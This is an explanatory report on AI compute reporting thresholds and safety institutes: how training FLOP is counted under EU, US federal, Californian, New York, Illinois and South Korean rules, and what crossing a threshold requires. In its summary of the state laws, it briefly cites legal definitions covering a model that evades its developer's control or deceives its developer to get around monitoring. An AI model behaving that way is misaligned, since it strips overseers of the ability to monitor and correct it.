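# Compute reporting thresholds and national AI safety institutes: what they monitor and how they are mandated

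## Training compute, reporting thresholds and safety institutes: the basic ideas

Governments monitor advanced artificial intelligence mainly through two instruments. The first is a reporting duty, which requires a company to notify a public authority once training a model has used more than a set amount of computation, and often comes with further obligations. The second is a public body that tests models for dangerous abilities, which the first countries to set one up called an AI safety institute. Both instruments date from the autumn of 2023, and governments have since repealed, softened, copied or renamed much of what they created then.

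Reporting thresholds and safety institutes both focus on the same small group of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, which have many uses, some of them harmful. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models. Several laws also use that term, usually in the narrower sense of a model whose training took more than a stated amount of computation.

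### Training compute

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training means finding good values for them. A computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a file of parameters, called the "weights", that the developer can run or publish and that someone else could steal.

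Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations over the whole training process. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a machine works, just as a car's speed measures how fast it covers distance.

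Heim and Koessler use the example of the Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centres when they wrote. It is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A company would need some 530,000 of these chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in a week, or about 10,000 to reach it in a year. In practice it would need more, because chips in a real training run do not work at their rated speed all the time.

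Specialists also confuse the two units. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expands FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second" in a passage about legal thresholds that count total operations. The mistake matters because some rules do concern speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one reporting threshold for models, in total operations, and another for computing clusters, in operations per second. A company could fall under the cluster rule by owning the machines, whatever it ran on them.

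The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the Biden order set one ten times higher, at 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, developers need roughly twenty months to get from the European threshold to the American one.

After the long first training run, called pre-training, developers train a model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning) or reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly (reinforcement learning). Heim and Koessler would leave this further work out of a compute threshold. By their figures, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Those figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, so they can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Heim and Koessler also thought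 it impractical to measure compute again each time someone downstream adjusts a model. By contrast, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act adds up the computation from every activity meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. One reason to count this work is that, as Heim and Koessler report, improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

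A finished model also performs operations each time it produces an answer. These are called inference compute, and a training threshold doesn't count those used to answer users' requests. Inference compute also affects capability, because a model given more compute to work on a problem can solve tasks that it fails with less. The UK's institute, AISI, reported in mid-2026 that standard evaluations cap the compute an AI agent may use, and that a higher cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks the agent can solve and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. Two offices using different caps could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, even with the same training compute on record.

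### Why governments want early notice

A developer learns what its model can do before anyone else, because its engineers watch the model during training and run the first tests. Weeks or months may pass before a public release. During that time, the company's staff may already be using the model in their work, while officials know of it only if someone tells them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, treats this information gap between developers, governments and the public as a central problem for policy.

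Training compute became the trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and does so anyway for its own budget. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and nobody can observe a model's effects on society until people use it. A duty that has to take effect before release must depend on something the company can know by then. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes much the same view, arguing that the main reason to use compute in law is that it easily identifies systems of concern in advance, "albeit imperfectly".

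Heim and Koessler add that firms that rent out computing power could confirm how much a customer used without revealing how the customer's model works, and that a high threshold mostly spares small companies because computation costs money. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers less wealthy developers every year. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, also keeps rising, so the threshold misses capable models trained with less compute.

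Anthropic's Mythos, which had a restricted release in April 2026, shows why advance warning matters to officials. According to CSIS, the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human guidance led the White House to consider a government review of the most capable models before deployment. The order that followed in June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on voluntary cooperation instead. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.

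That window depends on a planned release. Developers may ask the government about a model still under development, but the order sets no date by which officials should see a model that a company keeps for its own use. The Biden order applied earlier in the process, requiring companies to notify the government of ongoing and planned development above its compute threshold.

A FLOP figure gives officials early notice of a large model but very little information about what the model will be able to do. Developers cannot always supply that information either. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers alone can fully understand the technology and its risks, so they argue for having outsiders assess it.

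### Threshold, duty, evaluator and regulator

News coverage and political debate tend to run together four things that a law can combine in almost any way.

A threshold determines who is covered. Bommasani and colleagues define it as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives those above it more scrutiny than those below. Such rules are common outside AI. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises American banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely. Some laws also allow designation, an official decision that a particular model or company is covered whether or not it meets a threshold. The EU combines the two methods. The US order of June 2026 has no compute threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency instead designates "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their ability in cyberattack and defence.

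A duty is what those covered by a threshold must do, and it can be light or demanding wherever the threshold is set. It may be a single notification, or it may also include testing, security measures and reports of serious incidents, as in the EU. Heim and Koessler want compute to work only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would lead to government notification and closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny, more than the FLOP count, would determine which safeguards a model needs. Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of compute thresholds, but they similarly argue that lawmakers should not use them alone and, if they use them at all, should use them as an initial screen that takes little effort.

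The evaluator who tests a model can be its developer, a contractor the developer pays, or an outside body such as a safety institute. The current American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Its NIST page lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack, biological threats and chemical weapons. Nothing on the list would let CAISSI demand a model or stop a release.

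A regulator can compel or punish. In the EU, the regulator is the European Commission, which receives the notifications and can also designate models. Without a regulator, a duty may have very little effect. Bommasani and colleagues recall an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and very few concluded that it did.

Crossing a threshold therefore does not mean that a model is dangerous or that anyone outside the developer has tested it. Testing by an institute does not mean that anyone has approved the model.

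### The five parts of a mandate

A safety institute's mandate is what its government has authorised it to do. An institute's name is a poor guide to its mandate. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. Mandates are better compared by five features.

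An institute's legal basis determines how easily a government can change its other features. An institute may be based on a statute, an executive order or only a minister's decision. The conversion of the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI began with an announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. An institute with its own statute would have been harder to change this way.

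Access covers which models the institute sees, in what form and when. Testers who get the public version a week before launch can learn less than testers who get the model a month earlier, with its safeguards switched off, along with the developer's own results. Where access is voluntary, the developer has a say in all three.

If a company refuses to cooperate or a test finds something alarming, what an institute can do depends on whether it has the power to require documents, order changes, delay a release or impose a fine. The UK institute, AISI, describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments, which leaves any such decision to others. The US order of June 2026 states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

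Publication practices range from open reports to secrecy. In the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised to make the institute's work "available to the world". Under the American order of 2026, cyber benchmarking is classified, and officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A legitimate argument for secrecy is that a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would also help an attacker. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the testing was any good.

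A safety institute needs independence from both AI developers and the government of the day. Bommasani and colleagues value outside evaluators because they are free of commercial and contractual ties to developers. A public institute sells no models, but if it can test them only with the developers' agreement, it has a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. As for independence from government, NIST gives CAISI the tasks of assessing AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. These tasks can conflict, for instance when a test result would give a foreign regulator grounds to act.

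### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **October 2023:** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the US government about models above 10^26 operations.
- **November 2023:** The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute, by AISI's own account the first in the world.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act entered into force, with a presumption that general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk.
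- **January 2025:** President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and its reporting duties lapsed.
- **September 2025:** California's governor signed SB 53, which obliges frontier developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified cyber testing and voluntary early access for the government.

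## How training compute is counted

Developers can calculate a model's training compute from its design and the amount of data it trained on, or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and let developers use either. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

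### Counting from the model's design

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training.

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token in a training step. The forward pass, which computes the model's output, takes about 2 FLOP because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error, takes about 4 FLOP because it involves two calculations, each the same size as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on each parameter, and the other carries the error back through the model's layers.

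Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold but well below 10^26.

Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. Among the European Commission's anonymous examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Repeated data counts each time it is used. One developer ran the same 61 billion tokens through its model 164 times, and the Commission counts this as 10 trillion tokens.

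Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, P should include only the parameters active for each token. Training a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the European threshold. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Its general rule, the number of passes times the operations in each pass, gives the right total for both designs.

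The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a text, which grows with the text's length. The Commission treats this computation as negligible if the model has many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens it can take in at once. Practically every language model meets that condition, since even a small one has hundreds of millions of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on scaling laws the Commission cites, applied the one-twelfth condition to the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it), which is much smaller than the number of parameters. The formula can therefore undercount noticeably when a developer trains on very long texts.

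### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, U the utilisation and L the running time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It falls well short of 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

A developer running 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation gets 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^26 FLOP at that speed takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same chips reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than three days.

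Developers often publish chip-hours instead, which are the product of N and L. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation the total would be a fifth lower, so a developer that guesses its utilisation can easily be wrong by that much.

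To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. The Commission excludes this recomputation from the total. If a developer repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, so counting every operation would make the total a third too high.

The Commission accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, gives a figure accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This margin of error affects only models close to the threshold.

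Developers should estimate training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the Commission expects them to track the compute they actually use. A developer that has to notify the Commission gives the figure to two significant digits and explains the calculation.

### What belongs in the total

Both formulas give the compute of a single training run. A finished model may result from several runs and may be trained on text generated by other models, so a law also has to specify which runs to count and whether to include the compute used to generate that text.

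As a general rule, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including all compute that directly changes its parameters. It lists exclusions, which it may revise as methods change. For models that don't pose systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly changes the parameters.

California's rule is much shorter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation, abandoned runs or merging, so developers have to decide for themselves whether these count.

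Fine-tuning by the developer counts in both places. In the EU it can also count after release, because the Commission treats everything the developer does from the start of pre-training as work on the same model. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the European threshold a year later through further training. The Commission bases this reading on an explanatory passage in the AI Act, but that passage mentions only work "prior to deployment".

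Reinforcement learning also counts under both rules. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters according to how well each attempt did. Producing the attempts is inference, even though it happens during training. The Commission's general rule appears to cover it, since the model could not learn without the attempts, but California's wording does not settle whether it counts. The Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that learns to score the attempts. These details matter more than they used to because some newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computation, as *Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, points out.

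Synthetic data is training data generated by an AI model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the same model generates the samples and is trained on the best 10, and all samples are the same length, the 2-and-6 arithmetic above gives 200 units of compute for generation and 60 for training. The Commission counts all 260 units. Counting only the 10 samples used would give 80.

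The exclusion for public data exists because developers often can't tell synthetic text on the internet from other text. But read literally, the exclusion would also let a developer lower its total by publishing data it had generated itself, although its competitors could then use that data.

In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another, called the parent. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. It does count the compute used to generate synthetic training data with the parent, if that data is not public. Suppose a parent with a trillion active parameters generates 2 trillion non-public tokens, which takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on them takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The new model's total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the European threshold, even if training the parent took 10^26. This is probably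 the largest gap in the European count, since the smaller model can gain much of the parent's ability while the parent's training compute is left out. California's definition has no specific rule on distillation.

In the EU, compute from an abandoned training run doesn't count if the developer discards the results and people only learn from the failure, but it does count if the developer uses the run's parameters to start another. Compute used for safety testing never counts, because testing doesn't improve the model. California's definition covers the compute used to train the model in question, which suggests that a discarded run doesn't count there either. Starting a run can still bring a company under the California law, because its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use enough compute.

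Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging their parameters. The European Commission adds up the compute that went into the combined parameters. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above a threshold that neither crossed alone. If both started from the same pre-trained model, counting that shared part once would make sense, but the guidelines have no rule on this. In California, merging might be a "material modification", but the law doesn't define the term.

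Low-precision arithmetic represents numbers with fewer digits, which lets a chip do more operations per second. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, and California's definition makes no distinction either. A developer using the hardware method must use the chip's peak speed at the precision used in training. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the wrong speed would halve or double the result. California's definition also names integer operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training with whole numbers. The European threshold refers only to floating-point operations.

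### The one-third rule for modified models

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the legal provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that further trained the whole model on 1 trillion tokens would use 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 6% of the original, and would not become a provider. It would have to train on more than 5.2 trillion tokens to pass one-third. The Commission made the test relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model.

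A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. If the original model poses systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally considers a model that generates language, images or video to be general-purpose. The substitute is usually stricter than the real test. In the Llama example, a company relying on it would become a provider after training on about 1.4 trillion tokens. A modifier that can find the parameter and token counts therefore has good reason to estimate the original compute from them.

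The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present. The test applies to each modification separately, so several companies could each add a fifth of the original compute in turn without any of them becoming a provider. If the original developer did the same work, all of that compute would count toward the model's total. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear which of them modified the model, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

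California has no one-third rule. Its law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's 10^26 FLOP model therefore seems to fall outside the law, even though the model's total compute remains above the threshold.

### Who can check a declared figure

The developer has the best records of the number of chips, the running time, the measured speed, the parameters and the tokens. The European Commission expects it to document its method, assumptions and the uncertainty. An inspector with access to those records could calculate the total both ways and compare the results, which is one of the checks that Erben and colleagues discuss. Suppose a developer ran the 100,000 chips from the earlier example for 29 days on one model and declared 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That implies a utilisation of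 only 20%, and the inspector could ask why it was so low. But the developer supplies both sets of numbers and could falsify them together.

A cloud provider's records, which are independent of the developer, show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. This sets an upper limit on the compute. For the same 29 days, the limit is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which assumes full utilisation. To work out the real figure, an inspector also needs to know the actual utilisation and whether the customer used some of the chips for other models or for answering users' requests. This check is unavailable when a developer trains in its own data centres.

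Researchers outside the industry estimate training compute from what companies publish or journalists find out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a list of such estimates. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126, more than a third of the candidates, that might be.

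The error can be large because the uncertainties multiply. An outsider might know only that a company used between 50,000 and 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, for 60 to 120 days, at 30% to 50% utilisation. The total could then be between 7.8 × 10^25 and 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the outsider could not tell whether the model crossed the American threshold. Details of the training method would help, but Erben and colleagues found that the Chinese firm DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared them. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. Outside estimates can show that a declared figure is implausible, but they are too rough to enforce a threshold when a model is close to it.

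The European Commission can also require documents from model providers and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission sent its first formal requests in August 2026. Mondaq reports that they concerned safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring and copyright, so they do not yet show how closely the Commission will examine compute figures.

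California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but the report doesn't have to include training compute, so there may be no declared figure to check. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how far outsiders can verify who is covered, and aim for definitions that make this possible (text archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

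All these checks work only if officials know about the training run. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues consider protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. California already bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report violations of SB 53 to the state's attorney general.

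## Which laws use a compute threshold, and what crossing it requires

The European Union, South Korea and California have laws in force that use a compute threshold, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. A US federal order also used one from October 2023 until January 2025. The main threshold is always 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but the legal effects of crossing it differ. The federal order required companies to tell the government about their training plans. In the EU, the developer must notify the European Commission, and the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. The three states use the threshold to determine which companies must publish safety information, but they don't require anyone to report crossing it. South Korea combines the threshold with other conditions to decide which developers must manage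 and document risks.

### The repealed federal order

Executive Order 14110 covered "dual-use foundation models", its term for broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Nobody can test a model for these threats before training it, so the order used training compute as a stopgap. Until the Commerce Department defined better technical criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

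For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or protein data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biological models are usually much smaller than language models, and the worry was that one could help somebody design a pathogen. The cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier examples would take 29 days to reach the general threshold and about 42 minutes to reach the biological one.

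Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they secured it. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Companies had to report on an ongoing basis, even if they only intended to train such a model.

The order was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully withholds information required under that law risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. Because President Biden relied on an existing law, he didn't need Congress to pass a new one, and President Trump could end the duty on his first day in office by revoking the order.

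In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a quarterly reporting rule, which it never finalised. Each quarter, a company would have told the department whether it was training a model above 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. A run planned six months ahead would have appeared in at least one report before it began. But a company that decided on a 29-day run early in a quarter could have finished it before the next report was due.

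### The European Union

Two compute thresholds apply under the EU AI Act. The first, 10^23 FLOP, marks a language model as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The model's provider, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The provider doesn't have to notify the Commission that the model exists.

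The second figure, 10^25 FLOP, is the threshold for systemic risk. Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds the threshold.

The provider must then notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The two weeks start when the model meets the test or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The notification must include the information showing that the model meets or will meet the test. The second starting point exists because developers allocate their computing power in advance, according to an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

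As worded, Article 52 bases the duty to notify on high-impact capabilities and not directly on compute, so a provider whose model reached such capabilities with 8 × 10^24 FLOP should also notify. It would be hard to prove when that provider knew about the capabilities, whereas the date a training run passes 10^25 FLOP can be calculated from the developer's records.

A provider that wants to contest the presumption must submit its arguments with the notification. It must show that the model, because of its specific characteristics, "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite meeting the test. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission expects the provider to base this argument on the model's capabilities. Plausible cases include a model trained with a great deal of compute on a narrow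 range of data that performs far below the best models on most tasks, and a model that is weak because its training run went badly.

The provider bears the burden of proof throughout. If its arguments aren't sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them, and the model then counts as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and doesn't suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. A provider whose model crosses the threshold during training may have to notify the Commission before it has a finished model whose capabilities it can test.

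Besides notifying the Commission, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for incident reports that vary with the severity of the incident, as CSIS notes. The Commission must publish a current list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. If it learns of a model that it was not notified about, it can designate that model as having systemic risk.

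Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules intentionally or negligently. *Article 101*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

The European Commission has said that these rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. An American company can therefore have obligations to the EU for a model even if it has none to its own government. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law and describes it as "currently under review".

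### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws have much the same design. CSIS traces their high compute thresholds to Biden's order, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* makes the same connection for Illinois. The states kept the order's figure of 10^26 but dropped its reporting duty, so none of them requires a developer to tell officials that a particular model is about to cross the threshold or has crossed it.

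In each state, a company that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It is also a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law applies only to frontier developers, and large ones have to meet more requirements. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a new company can spend heavily on training without becoming a large frontier developer.

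Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a company in the lower tier must include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. The report does not have to discuss the model's dangers, but any public statements the developer makes about catastrophic risk from its models must not be materially false or misleading.

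A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures unreleased model weights and decides whether to release a model. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" these matters, whereas California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. All three states require an annual review of the framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

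Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and they are the main way state officials could learn of a powerful model that a company uses but hasn't released. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to send them, so it can use a model internally indefinitely without telling the state anything, unless there is an incident.

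The laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The harm must result from certain actions by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

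Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report "critical safety incidents", but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

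#### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity.

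#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It adopts most of California's definitions and keeps its 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but shortens the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

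New York also requires large frontier developers to register. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must also pay a share of the state's costs of administering the law. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened a registration portal and a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) would implement the law. The statute places the implementing office within the Department of Financial Services.

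The statement must give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The law doesn't require it to include training compute or model names, although the office can ask for more. Officials can therefore learn from registration which companies work above the threshold, but not how many models each company has above it or how large those models are. A company must renew its statement every two years and whenever the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed and can impose a fine of $1,000 a day on those that fail to file.

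The act also applies to frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which must publish the basic transparency report and report incidents within 72 hours. News reports can give the impression that these companies are exempt. The Paypers, for instance, describes the act as applying to large frontier developers. The act exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research.

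#### Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, which the Illinois General Assembly published as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and deadlines of 72 and 24 hours. Incident reports go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the agency and renew it every year, rather than every two years as in New York.

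Large developers need a published framework and an annual independent audit of their compliance only from 1 January 2028. The transparency reports, however, start in 2027 and must summarise risk assessments that the developer carried out under its framework. A company can use a framework it already has for California or New York, but a company without one could apparently publish a 2027 report containing very little about risk.

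The Illinois law has the same maximum penalties as New York's, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, the version that passed the first chamber, also included New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement.

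#### When the deadlines start and whom the penalties reach

The gap between the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines can widen because they run from different moments. Suppose a developer finds evidence on 1 March that supports a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, and confirms the incident on 10 March. In Illinois the 72 hours run from the reasonable belief, so the report is due on 4 March. In New York they run from that point "or" from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, and the law doesn't specify which governs, so the report could be due on 4 March or 13 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which the law doesn't define. If discovery means confirmation, the report is due on 25 March. A developer that operates in all three states will probably work to the Illinois deadline.

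The main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that fails to publish its transparency report or hides an incident breaks the law but cannot be fined under these clauses. For companies above the revenue threshold, the fines are small relative to their size. A company with $10 billion in revenue would pay at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.01% of a year's revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million.

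Federal law could also displace these rules. According to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and California's act states that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie reported in late November 2026 that Congress had not yet passed any of the proposed federal requirements. If a suitable federal rule on incident reporting is adopted, all three states have a procedure for accepting compliance with it instead of with their own rules.

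### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes safety duties on companies whose AI systems exceed a training-compute threshold, and it leaves the figure to a presidential decree, which the government can change more easily than a law. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It applies the duties only to systems that also use the most advanced AI technology of the time and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

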